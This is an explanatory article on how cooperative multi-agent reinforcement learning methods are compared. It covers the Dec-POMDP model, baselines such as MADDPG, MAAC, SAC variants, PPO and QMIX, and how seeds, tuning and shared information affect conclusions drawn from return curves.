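# Fair Comparison of Multi-Agent and Independent Reinforcement Learning: Baselines, Random Seeds and What Few-Seed Return Curves Can Establish

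## Teams of learning agents and how methods for training them are compared

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once and share a single reward. For example, three robots might work in a warehouse where each sees only the few squares of floor around it, and the whole team scores when one of them delivers the right shelf to a workstation. The robots cannot tell from the shared score whose move earned it.

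Each robot in such a team can learn alone from its own observations, or the training procedure can pool what all the robots see and do, which is easy in a simulator. Researchers who propose a pooling method usually report that it beats learning alone, and usually support this with return curves. The return is the sum of rewards in one episode (one full attempt at the task), and a return curve plots the mean return over a handful of training runs against the number of training steps. Whether these curves support the claim depends on how the researchers designed the comparison.

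### The formal model

The standard model of these tasks is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it with nine parts. $\mathbb{I}$ is the set of $n$ agents, $\mathbb{S}$ the set of states and $\mathbb{A}_i$ the set of actions open to agent $i$. At each step all agents act simultaneously, and their actions form a joint action $\mathbf{a}$. $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$ is the probability of then moving from state $s$ to $s'$, and $R(s,\mathbf{a})$ is the single reward shared by the team. Instead of the state, agent $i$ receives an observation $o_i$ from its set $\mathbb{O}_i$, with probabilities given by $O$. An episode lasts $\mathcal{H}$ steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Each agent needs a policy $\pi_i(a_i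 \mid h_i)$, a rule for choosing an action from its own history $h_i$ of past actions and observations, and the aim is to find the set of policies with the highest expected return.

The problem becomes far harder in the worst case when each agent must act on only its own observations. An algorithm can solve a fully observed single-agent problem in time polynomial in its size, whereas finite-horizon Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete, which Amato describes as essentially doubly exponential. For most tasks of interest, researchers therefore cannot compute the best policy and measure a learned team against it. They compare methods with each other instead, so their conclusions depend heavily on which methods they choose.

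### Three ways to train a team

The most direct approach is to treat the team as a single agent. A joint controller takes in every observation and chooses every action, both during and after training, so any single-agent algorithm can be used. However, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. Two robots with five actions each have 25 joint actions, while ten such robots have $5^{10}$, nearly ten million. The set of joint observations grows in the same way. The Multi-Agent Transformer, a neural network that picks actions one agent at a time, chooses among only 50 options in total for those ten robots, because the counts add instead of multiplying. But each robot's choice then depends on what the robots before it chose and on what all of them observed, so the robots must communicate while they work. Amato points out that many researchers nonetheless classify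 this method as decentralised execution, so labels in this field need checking.

Independent learning sits at the other end. Each agent runs a single-agent algorithm on its own observations and treats its teammates as part of the environment, so it still has five actions to weigh however large the team. What it loses is a guarantee. Take Q-learning, in which agent $i$ keeps an estimate $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$ of the return it can expect after taking action $a_i$ at history $h_i$, and corrects the estimate after every step. The agent first works out a target $y$ from the reward $r$ it has just received and the best value it expects at its next history $h_i'$:

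$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_i(h_i', b)$$

where $b$ runs over the agent's own actions. It then moves the old estimate towards the target by a fraction $\alpha$, the step size:

$$Q_i^{\text{new}}(h_i,a_i) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(h_i,a_i) + \alpha\,y$$

For a single agent that sees the full state, these estimates converge to the true values under mild conditions. The proof needs the same action in the same state to have the same odds of each outcome throughout training. With teammates present, those odds depend on the teammates. Supposing for simplicity that everyone sees the state, agent $i$ experiences the transition probabilities

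$$P_i(s' \mid s,a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(\mathbf{a}_{-i} \mid s)\, T(s,(a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i}),s')$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all the other agents and $\pi_{-i}$ for their policies. If the teammates hold their policies fixed, $P_i$ is fixed too and agent $i$ has an ordinary single-agent problem. If they are also learning, $\pi_{-i}$ changes with every update and old experience describes a world that no longer exists. This is non-stationarity, or the "moving target problem" in the list of multi-agent difficulties that Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2020), in *A Very Condensed Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, drew up.

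A related weakness, noted by Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, is that an independent learner cannot always tell bad luck in the environment from the effects of a teammate's exploration. In some environments, this prevents it from learning the best policy.

Independent Q-learning often works well in practice despite lacking a convergence guarantee, and it is still an open question under what assumptions it converges. Convergence is better understood for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly in the direction that raises expected return. The team's gradient splits exactly into one gradient per agent, so if all agents update at the same time on the same episodes, the team climbs to a local optimum, though it may be a poor one.

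Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) is the compromise, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the dominant one in cooperative work. Training may use the full state, the joint action or the other agents' observations, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own observations. Many CTDE methods use a critic, a learned estimate of future return that guides the policy updates. The critic takes in joint information during training and is not used afterwards. The textbook stresses that CTDE is a design principle covering several quite different algorithms, so a result for one of them is weak evidence about the rest.

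Comparing CTDE with independent learning makes sense because both produce a set of policies that each run on local information, so any difference in return must come from the training. The distinction between them is less clear than the definitions suggest, however. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe their method as independent learning although all their agents share one set of network weights, while Amato counts such parameter sharing as adding centralised information. Fully decentralised training, in which agents share no observations, parameters or gradients, is a stricter condition than "independent" usually means in a table of results.

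### Early comparisons

Researchers have compared independent and cooperating learners for more than thirty years. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained Q-learning hunters to chase randomly moving prey on a grid, and knew of no earlier study that had compared equal numbers of independent and cooperating learners. The effect of cooperation depended on what the hunters shared. When two hunters updated one common policy, or replayed each other's successful chases, they learned faster than independent hunters but reached the same final performance. Sharing what they saw helped when they had a wide field of view, but made training worse with the narrowest one, because a short-sighted scout could not stay near the prey long enough for its partner to learn to catch up.

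Cooperation helped most clearly in tasks where two hunters had to close in on a prey together. Independent hunters could not tell whether a partner was near or far. Hunters that could sense their partner learned more slowly at first, because they had many more situations to learn about, but later outperformed the independent hunters. Two details of Tan's study limit what this implies for CTDE. The successful hunters still sensed their partners in the test trials, so part of the gain may come from better information during execution, which CTDE does not allow. The learning curves for these joint tasks also show only one run for each kind of hunter, which Tan labels typical, rather than an average across runs.

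Five years later, Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, reduced the problem to repeated games with no changing state. In the simplest game, two agents each choose one of two actions and receive 10 if they match and nothing if they do not. An independent learner keeps one value for each of its own actions. A joint-action learner sees what its partner did, keeps a value for each of the four combinations, and tracks how often the partner has made each choice. Despite this extra information, joint-action learners coordinated only somewhat sooner than independent learners, averaged over 100 trials.

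The explanation applies well beyond this game. To choose an action, the joint-action learner reduces its four values to two, one for each of its own actions, weighting each combination by how likely the partner's half of it seems. The results are close to the average rewards that an independent learner estimates directly from experience, so the rule for choosing actions discards most of the joint-action learner's extra knowledge. Claus and Boutilier also proved that, if exploration fades suitably, both kinds of learner settle on an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. An equilibrium is a combination from which no agent gains by changing its action alone. When they replaced the selection rule with one that favoured actions with a high possible payoff, joint-action learners reached the best equilibrium in a preliminary test on a harder game.

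Atif and Atif (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, returned to the hunters with many more controls. They had two predators chase two prey on small grids, with ten independent runs per condition, each with its own seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices). Independent Q-learners each chose among 5 actions, while the central version learned one table over a team's 25 joint actions. On both grids, centrally trained predators took longer to catch prey, and centrally trained prey were easier to catch. Central learning had one clear success, in one setting on the smaller grid, where capture time fell from 40.8 steps to 23.7 when both predators acted on the best joint action instead of each averaging over what its partner might do. This fits the 1998 diagnosis fairly well, although the same change did not help in any setting on the larger grid. One predator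 could catch prey alone in this task, so teamwork was not essential.

They found that on the larger grid, with both teams trained by the same method, the rule for choosing between equally valued actions determined which team usually finished the hunt sooner. Under the programs' usual rules, independent learners took the first such action on the list and central learners took one at random, and independent learners finished sooner in five of six settings. When both chose at random, central learners finished sooner in five of six. The rule, which few authors would think to report, mattered because most moves on that grid were still choices among actions the agents had never tried, which all looked equally good.

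### One comparison from start to finish

Comparing methods that use neural networks involves many more such decisions. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) recorded their decisions in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* in enough detail to follow one through.

They began by choosing tasks, which settles what "better" can mean. An environment is a simulator, and a task is one scenario or map within it. Papoudakis and colleagues used 25 tasks, drawn from two small matrix games and the first four of these six environments, all of which recur in the literature:

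- The Multi-Agent Particle Environments (MPE) are simple two-dimensional worlds in which agents steer towards landmarks, chase one another or pass on directions.
- In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) each agent commands one unit in a battle from the video game StarCraft II, against an enemy team that the computer controls.
- In Level-Based Foraging agents on a grid collect food, and an item yields only when the levels of the agents lifting it add up to at least its own.
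- The Multi-Robot Warehouse rewards robots only for completed deliveries of requested shelves, so an untrained team may go a very long time without any reward.
- Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and may give only a limited number of hints.
- Multi-agent MuJoCo divides the joints of one simulated robot body among several agents, which must together make it move.

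Baselines are the methods against which a researcher measures the one of interest. Papoudakis and colleagues had no new method to promote and compared nine established ones, including three independent learners, four methods with centralised critics and two that split a joint value into one part per agent. Off-policy methods store old experience and reuse it, while on-policy methods discard it after updating. Papoudakis and colleagues therefore gave the on-policy methods ten times as many training steps, for example 20 million against 2 million in MPE. They justify this by arguing that simulated steps take little compute. Someone training physical robots would want a different rule, and the methods might then rank differently.

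The group then tuned each method's settings, such as the learning rate, that must be fixed before training starts. They picked one task in each environment, tried a grid of settings for each method with three seeds per combination, and kept the combination with the highest evaluation return. They used those settings for every other task in that environment. This procedure treats the methods alike, but it favours any method whose good settings carry over from the chosen task to the others.

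For the final experiments they trained each method with five seeds, probably because more would have taken too much computing time. These experiments took 138,916 hours of processor time, not counting the tuning, and fifty seeds would have taken well over a million.

Each training run in the four environments included 41 evaluations at regular intervals, each consisting of 100 episodes played with learning switched off. The resulting 4,100 evaluation episodes per run measure one trained team's performance with some precision, but they are weak evidence of how the next run of the same method would turn out. The sample for estimating that variation is only five runs.

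The group plotted mean return against training steps, with a shaded band for the 95% confidence interval. For their overview, they rescaled the returns and averaged them over all the tasks in an environment. Other choices are common. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, for example, plotted the median share of battles won, with a band from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The shaded bands in the two papers therefore show different quantities, and their widths are not directly comparable.

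Finally, to rank the methods, Papoudakis and colleagues summarized each return curve with two numbers. The maximum return is the mean over the five seeds at the evaluation point where that mean was highest. The average return covers all evaluations in the run, so it also reflects how quickly a method learns. A method that improves fast and then stalls can therefore rank first on average return but not on maximum return. In the table of maximum returns, they set the highest value for each task in bold and put an asterisk beside every method whose result did not differ significantly from it. Readers could not take such reporting for granted. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues complained in the same year that deep reinforcement learning had no common practice for statistical testing, and that cherry-picked results were one consequence.

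## The usual baselines and what each one tests

Most baselines in papers on cooperative multi-agent learning adapt a single-agent algorithm to a team. Each agent runs its own copy of the algorithm, and in some versions the critic also receives information from every agent. Comparing versions with and without this shared information shows what it adds, but only if both use the same single-agent algorithm. Published comparisons often use different ones, so the update rules differ in other ways too.

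### DDPG and MADDPG

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) is an algorithm for continuous actions, such as the force a motor applies. In independent DDPG, agent $i$ has a policy network $\mu_i$ with weights $\theta_i$, which turns its observation $o_i$ into one definite action. It also has a local critic $Q_i(o_i,a_i)$, which estimates the return that follows action $a_i$. The agent stores its experience in a replay buffer $\mathcal{D}$ and trains the critic on random samples from it, reducing the average of $(Q_i(o_i,a_i)-y_i)^2$, where the target is

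$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i'\big(o_i',\, \mu_i'(o_i')\big)$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's reward, which is the same for everyone in a cooperative task, and $o_i'$ is its next observation. $Q_i'$ and $\mu_i'$ are slowly updated copies of the two networks, which stop the target from jumping at every update. The policy then follows the gradient

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\;\nabla_{a_i} Q_i(o_i,a_i)\big|_{a_i=\mu_i(o_i)}\Big]$$

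where $J$ is the expected return. The right-hand factor measures how the critic's estimate changes when the action changes slightly, and the left-hand factor measures how the weights change the action.

Multi-agent DDPG, or MADDPG, comes from Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*. It leaves the policy as it is and gives each agent a centralised critic $Q_i(\mathbf{o},a_1,\dots,a_n)$, where $\mathbf{o}$ contains the observations of all $n$ agents. The target and the gradient become

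$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i'\big(\mathbf{o}',\, \mu_1'(o_1'),\dots,\mu_n'(o_n')\big)$$

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\;\nabla_{a_i} Q_i(\mathbf{o},a_1,\dots,a_n)\big|_{a_i=\mu_i(o_i)}\Big]$$

In the gradient, the teammates' actions come from the replay buffer.

Lowe and colleagues gave two reasons to expect an improvement. One concerns non-stationarity. Once the critic knows every action, the odds of the next state no longer depend on anyone's policy:

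$$P(s'\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_n,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)=P(s'\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_n)$$

However, this settles only the next step. The return after that still depends on how the teammates act, so the critic has to keep tracking their changing policies.

Their other reason is that policy-gradient updates get noisier as the number of agents grows. Suppose $n$ agents each pick one of two actions at random, and the team earns a reward only if all of them pick the first. A policy-gradient update from a single attempt then points in the right direction with probability $0.5^n$, which is one in four for two agents and about one in a thousand for ten. A critic that takes the teammates' actions as input removes much of this noise.

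### Soft actor-critic with a local or a centralised critic

Soft actor-critic (SAC) uses a stochastic policy $\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)$, which gives each action a probability, and it rewards the agent for keeping that policy varied. The measure of variety is the entropy, $H(\pi_i)=-\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)]$. The agent maximises the discounted sum of $r+\beta H(\pi_i)$, where $\beta$ sets how much the entropy counts. The entropy term encourages exploration and makes the policy less likely to settle early on a poor action. In independent SAC the critic's target is

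$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\Big[Q_i'(o_i',a_i') - \beta\log\pi_i(a_i'\mid o_i')\Big],\qquad a_i'\sim\pi_i(\cdot\mid o_i')$$

and the policy update raises the expected value of $Q_i(o_i,a_i)-\beta\log\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)$.

SAC with a centralised critic replaces $Q_i(o_i,a_i)$ with $Q_i(\mathbf{o},\mathbf{a})$ in both places and draws the next joint action $\mathbf{a}'$ from all the agents' policies. The rest of the algorithm can stay the same. *A Maximum Mutual Information Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2020) calls the independent version I-SAC and the centralised-critic version MA-SAC.

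### Attention and counterfactual credit in MAAC

A centralised critic that simply joins all observations and actions into one long input becomes unwieldy in large teams. Iqbal and Sha (2018), in *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a critic that learns which teammates matter at each moment. Their method, MAAC, also builds on SAC. A small network $g_i$ first encodes each agent's observation and action as a vector $e_i=g_i(o_i,a_i)$. The critic of agent $i$ then combines its own vector with a weighted sum over the others:

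$$Q_i(\mathbf{o},\mathbf{a}) = f_i\Big(e_i,\ \sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij}\,h(Ve_j)\Big),\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(e_j^{\top}W_k^{\top}W_q e_i)}{\sum_{l\neq i}\exp(e_l^{\top}W_k^{\top}W_q e_i)}$$

Here $f_i$ is another small network, $h$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and $V$, $W_k$ and $W_q$ are learned matrices that all agents' critics share. The formula omits the rescaling that Iqbal and Sha apply to the exponents. The attention weight $w_{ij}$ is large when agent $j$'s encoding, multiplied by $W_k$, aligns with agent $i$'s encoding, multiplied by $W_q$. The weights add up to one, and the weighted sum has the same dimension however many teammates there are.

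MAAC also handles credit assignment, the problem of working out what each agent contributed to the reward. Its policy gradient is

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)\,\big(Q_i(\mathbf{o},\mathbf{a})-b_i(\mathbf{o},\mathbf{a}_{-i})-\beta\log\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)\big)\Big]$$

$$b_i(\mathbf{o},\mathbf{a}_{-i})=\sum_{a}\pi_i(a\mid o_i)\,Q_i\big(\mathbf{o},(a,\mathbf{a}_{-i})\big)$$

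The term $b_i$ is a counterfactual baseline, which is a quantity inside the algorithm and unrelated to baseline methods. It holds the teammates' actions $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ fixed and averages the critic's estimated return over agent $i$'s possible actions, weighted by their probabilities under its policy. Suppose the critic estimates a return of 8 if a warehouse robot waits and 2 if it drives on, and the policy gives each action a probability of one half. The baseline is then 5. Waiting is 3 above it and driving on is 3 below, so the update favours waiting. Unlike MADDPG, MAAC samples all the actions in this gradient from the agents' current policies, because stored actions may come from policies that teammates no longer follow.

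### PPO and the value-based baselines

Six other methods appear regularly in results tables, and Papoudakis and colleagues included all of them in their benchmark.

- **Independent PPO (IPPO)** gives each agent proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far one update can move the policy. This limit lets the agent use each batch of fresh experience for several updates before discarding it. Its critic estimates future return from the agent's own history.
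- **Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO)** makes the same policy updates with a critic that estimates future return from joint information, such as the full state. The critic does not take actions as input.
- **Independent Q-learning (IQL)** is the method of the previous section with a neural network in place of the table of values. Each agent picks the action with the highest value, apart from some random exploration, and learns from a replay buffer.
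- **Value decomposition networks (VDN)** also give each agent its own value $Q_i$, but train the sum $Q_{\text{tot}}=\sum_i Q_i$ to predict the team's return. Each agent can then maximise its own term without knowing the others.
- **QMIX** replaces the sum with a learned mixing network, under the condition that $Q_{\text{tot}}$ never falls when any single $Q_i$ rises. The agents' separate best choices therefore still make up the best joint action according to $Q_{\text{tot}}$.
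- **Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA)** trains one centralised critic for the whole team and introduced the counterfactual baseline that MAAC later adapted. It learns only from fresh experience.

*Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) lists QMIX and COMA as methods that explicitly address credit assignment. If either outperforms an independent learner, the gain may come from better credit assignment as well as from more information.

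### What changes between two methods

| Method | Input to critic or value | Policy | Learning | Entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent DDPG | Own observation and action | Deterministic | Off-policy | No |
| MADDPG | All observations and actions | Deterministic | Off-policy | No |
| Independent SAC | Own observation and action | Stochastic | Off-policy | Yes |
| SAC with centralised critic | All observations and actions | Stochastic | Off-policy | Yes |
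| MAAC | All, weighted by attention | Stochastic | Off-policy | Yes |
| IPPO | Own history | Stochastic | On-policy | Optional |
| MAPPO | Joint information, no actions | Stochastic | On-policy | Optional |
| COMA | Joint information and all actions | Stochastic | On-policy | No |
| IQL | Own history and action | Highest own value | Off-policy | No |
| VDN | Own values, summed in training | Highest own value | Off-policy | No |
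| QMIX | Own values, mixed in training | Highest own value | Off-policy | No |

MADDPG and independent SAC differ in three of the four columns: critic input, policy type and entropy term. If $R$ stands for a method's mean return, the gap between them splits into two parts:

$$R_{\text{MADDPG}}-R_{\text{I-SAC}}=\underbrace{(R_{\text{MADDPG}}-R_{\text{I-DDPG}})}_{\text{centralised critic}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{I-DDPG}}-R_{\text{I-SAC}})}_{\text{DDPG instead of SAC}}$$

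Suppose independent DDPG gets a return of 40, MADDPG 55, independent SAC 60 and SAC with a centralised critic 75. The centralised critic raises the return of either algorithm by 15, and using DDPG instead of SAC lowers it by 20. A paper that compared only MADDPG with independent SAC would find MADDPG behind by 5 and wrongly suggest that centralisation does harm.

Independent SAC and SAC with a centralised critic differ in only one column, so the gap between them can be attributed to the centralised critic, at least for SAC. The same critic might add 15 to SAC and nothing to DDPG. To find out whether its effect depends on the algorithm, a researcher needs all four methods in the example, which form a two-by-two design.

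### What the MADDPG and MAAC papers compared

In 2017 Lowe and colleagues compared MADDPG with independent learners only. They used ten seeds for the tasks in which teams either clearly succeed or clearly fail, and three for the rest. In one ten-seed task, a speaker sees which landmark is the goal and has to tell a listener, who must move to it. The listener reached the right landmark in 84.0% of episodes with MADDPG and 32.0% with independent DDPG. Four other independent learners, including a deep Q-network, scored between 13.6% and 24.8%. The independent listeners typically learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks. Lowe and colleagues suggested that the speaker lacked a consistent learning signal because it lost reward for a correct message whenever the listener went the wrong way.

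MADDPG's advantage over DDPG was much smaller in cooperative navigation, where agents spread out to cover several landmarks. With three agents, the average distance to a landmark was 1.767 for MADDPG and 1.858 for DDPG, with 0.209 and 0.375 collisions per episode. With six agents, the distances were almost equal, at 3.345 and 3.350. These results come from three seeds, and the tables list means without any measure of spread. The comparison is still well chosen, because the two methods differ only in the critic. The results support adding a centralised critic to DDPG in tasks that depend on communication, but they do not show how MADDPG compares with a better independent learner.

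A year later, Iqbal and Sha controlled more carefully for the base algorithm. They ran MAAC, MADDPG, COMA and independent DDPG with six seeds each. Because MAAC uses SAC, they also built SAC versions of MADDPG and COMA, so that MAAC would not outperform them merely because SAC is a better algorithm. All methods had roughly the same total number of network weights, and they used the same tuned settings for each base algorithm regardless of the critic.

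MAAC did well in all three of Iqbal and Sha's tasks, while the other methods' results depended on the task. In one of the two new tasks, towers must guide rovers that cannot see their surroundings. Independent DDPG failed completely there, and both versions of MADDPG did well with eight agents. In the other new task, eight agents collect and bank treasure. Independent DDPG did surprisingly well, and both versions of MADDPG did badly. Iqbal and Sha attributed this to each agent's own observations already predicting its reward fairly well in the treasure task. MAAC's lead over the SAC version of MADDPG in that task grew from 17% with four agents to 98% with eight and 208% with twelve, measured on rewards rescaled by their range.

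The only independent learner in the MAAC experiments used DDPG, while MAAC used SAC, so we cannot tell how much of MAAC's lead over independent learning came from SAC and how much from the centralised critic.

### A ladder of baselines

Kim and colleagues filled that gap in 2020 while testing a method of their own, VM3-AC. It adds a reward for actions that predict one another. Agent $i$ maximises the discounted sum of

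$$r+\beta H(\pi_i)+\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{j\neq i}\Big[\log q(a_i\mid a_j,o_i,o_j)+\log q(a_j\mid a_i,o_i,o_j)\Big]$$

where $q$ is a learned estimate of how likely one agent's action is, given the other's. All the policies also receive the same random input during training, which allows their actions to vary together.

Most of the baselines in the VM3-AC paper differ from one another by only a component or two. Independent SAC has neither the centralised critic nor the prediction term. Adding a centralised critic gives MA-SAC, and adding the prediction term and the shared random input to MA-SAC gives VM3-AC. MA-AC is MA-SAC without the entropy term. MADDPG is an established competitor from outside this sequence.

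Kim and colleagues ran each method with seven seeds in three environments with continuous actions. The methods used the same learning rate, buffer size, batch size and layer sizes, and the two SAC baselines used the same $\beta$ in each task. VM3-AC had the highest returns, and MA-SAC had higher returns than independent SAC and MA-AC. Kim and colleagues concluded from the MA-SAC comparisons that the centralised critic and the entropy term both matter.

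Even in this series of baselines, some steps change two things at once. Every method except independent SAC used a critic design that emphasizes the agent's own observation and action. This difference was probably hard to avoid, since a local critic has no other inputs. The final step, to VM3-AC, adds both the prediction term and the shared random input, so Kim and colleagues also ran VM3-AC without the random input on a task where robots carry a package together. Its return was lower, which suggests that the random input helps beyond what the prediction term contributes.

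They left out only one method of the two-by-two design, independent DDPG. *A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which presents VM3-AC again, has no independent learner among its baselines. It adds two rival coordination methods and keeps MA-SAC only for a side experiment. Readers can see how VM3-AC ranks among cooperative methods but no longer what the centralised critic contributes.

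### MADDPG and discrete actions

DDPG's update rule needs the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the action. This slope exists for an action such as a motor's force, which can change by a small amount, but not for a robot's choice between up, down, left and right. Many popular tasks have discrete actions like these. PPO, Q-learning and SAC with a stochastic policy can handle them directly, but DDPG and MADDPG need an approximation.

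The usual one is the Gumbel-Softmax. The policy network gives each action $k$ a score $\zeta_k$, and the method turns the scores into fractions of an action:

$$\tilde a_k=\frac{\exp\big((\zeta_k+g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_l \exp\big((\zeta_l+g_l)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $g_k$ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, and $\tau$ is a temperature. If three actions have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the noise is added, a temperature of 1 gives them fractions of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.1 puts nearly all the weight on the first action, and 10 gives each action roughly a third. MADDPG uses a version in which the agent takes the single highest-scoring action but computes its gradient as if it had taken the mixture.

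The gradient is therefore computed for an action the agent never took, which makes it biased. A lower temperature reduces the bias, but *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020) notes that it also makes the gradient noisier. A higher temperature also makes the agent explore more, so tuning the temperature for either gradient quality or exploration can harm the other.

Papoudakis and colleagues blamed this bias for MADDPG's low returns in their two grid environments. Tilbury, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *Revisiting the Gumbel-Softmax in MADDPG*, tested this explanation by replacing the estimator and keeping nearly everything else the same, with five seeds on nine of the grid tasks. The replacement made no significant difference in the easiest tasks. In a warehouse with four robots, the best alternative raised the maximum return by 55%, from 2.68 to 4.16. Lowering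 the temperature alone raised it to 3.18. The bias is part of the problem, but perhaps not the largest part. MAPPO reached about 49 in the benchmark's version of that warehouse, though with more than five times as many training steps.

With discrete actions, MADDPG needs an approximation that independent PPO and SAC do not, so comparing it with either one adds a difference that the table of methods does not show. Independent DDPG needs the same approximation, so it is still a fair baseline for MADDPG.

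### Four questions a baseline can answer

The right baseline for testing whether a new component produces the gain is the same learner without that component. Iqbal and Sha ran MAAC with every attention weight fixed at $1/(n-1)$, so that the critic weighted all teammates equally. In cooperative navigation, this version scored −1.76 and full MAAC scored −1.74, each with an uncertainty of 0.05, so learned attention had no measurable benefit there. The fixed version did poorly in the rover-tower task, where each rover depends on one particular tower.

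Comparing a new method with the strongest one available tests whether it is useful for training a team, whatever the reason for any gain. In *Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning*, Lee, Jaques and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents for attending to the same parts of an image. They compared these agents with MADDPG, which they chose as a strong competitor because it had performed better than other methods in an earlier benchmark on similar navigation tasks. The joint-attention agents learned faster and earned more reward. Those agents also used PPO and a network with memory, so this comparison doesn't show that joint attention caused the gain, and Lee and colleagues tested that separately with other versions of their own method. The strongest available method may also be an independent learner, which a paper would miss if it compared its method only with centralised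 ones.

**Was anything learned?** Returns have no natural scale in many tasks, so a random policy's score serves as a reference point. In *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents*, Bolliger, Zauter and Ziegler (2025) compared their final scores in a navigation task with the starting scores of nearly random agents. The improvement shrank as teams grew, and after watching the trained agents they judged that only teams of two and three had learned effective policies. Their new methods roughly equalled MADDPG with four and five agents, but this is weak support for either because the agents had learned little. In the four-robot warehouse, VDN averaged 0.80 and IQL 0.72, but Papoudakis and colleagues concluded that neither had learned anything, so VDN's small lead is no evidence for value decomposition.

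**How much is left to gain?** A joint controller for the whole team gives a rough idea of what the team could achieve. In *CESMA*, Lin, Debord and colleagues (2019) trained such a controller with DDPG and then taught separate agents to imitate it from their own observations. In cooperative navigation, the controller needed about 50,000 episodes to reach a reward of −350, and the agents needed about 7,000 more to exceed −355. MADDPG took from 80,000 to more than 100,000 episodes to exceed −355. Lin and colleagues averaged these results over three runs.

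The separate agents lost almost nothing in that task, but in some other tasks they can't match a joint controller, however they are trained. Suppose a warehouse robot sees an empty corridor. A joint controller would send it forward if the far end is clear and hold it back if another robot is about to enter. The robot's own observation is the same in both cases, so its policy cannot always match the controller. When separate agents score below a joint controller, the cause may therefore be missing information during execution rather than poor training.

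A learned controller can also set the reference point too low. Atif and Atif's joint tables would have done this where they did worse than independent learners. A team that matches such a controller may still be far from the best possible return.

### What "decentralised" can mean

Researchers apply "decentralised" to both execution and training, sometimes loosely. Methods that use attention can differ in whether their agents must communicate while acting. The policy network in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies* (2025) takes in every agent's observations, so its agents must communicate, like those of the Multi-Agent Transformer. MAAC uses attention only in the critic, so its agents don't need to. VM3-AC is a milder case, in which agents can share a random input without sending messages. Kim and colleagues suggest giving all agents the same random-number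 generator and seed before they start. Their written-out algorithm instead sets this input to zero after training, so the agents don't need to share anything.

Training varies more, and parameter sharing is common even in methods classed as independent. In Papoudakis and colleagues' main results, independent PPO shares parameters across agents and takes each agent's identity as an extra input. If independent PPO and MAPPO both share weights across agents, comparing them still isolates the effect of the critic's input, but it does not show what agents could learn separately.

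Lee and colleagues' agents have no centralised critic and share no weights. But computing the joint-attention reward at each step requires comparing the attention maps of every pair of agents, so some part of the training system must collect all the maps.

The title of Bolliger and colleagues' paper promises full decentralisation, and in their basic version each agent keeps its own replay buffer, observations and rewards. Its critic nevertheless needs the true actions of all agents. In one of their networked versions, each agent also replaces its critic's weights $\phi_i$ after every learning interval with a weighted average over the team:

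$$\phi_i \leftarrow \sum_{j=1}^{n} C_{ij}\,\phi_j$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the weight agent $i$ gives to agent $j$. If each agent gives all the weight to itself, nothing passes between them. If $C_{ij}=1/n$ for every pair, all agents end up with the same critic, and Bolliger and colleagues themselves describe this setting as effectively fully centralised.

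## What must be held equal: information, samples, tuning and code

Even a well-chosen baseline can lose because it trained under worse conditions than its competitor. Six conditions can each open a gap in return between two equally good methods:

| Condition | Who gains when it differs | How to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Usually the method with more useful information | Same observations for both policies; vary only the critic |
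| Parameter sharing | The sharing method if agents are alike, the other if their roles differ | Share in both methods or in neither |
| Network size | Usually the larger network | Similar total number of weights |
| Environment steps | The method with more steps | Equal steps, or equal measured computing time |
| Tuning effort | The method with more trials | Equal search effort, then final runs on fresh seeds |
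| Code details | The method with the better-developed code | One codebase, with the same options open to both |

### Inputs, sharing and network size

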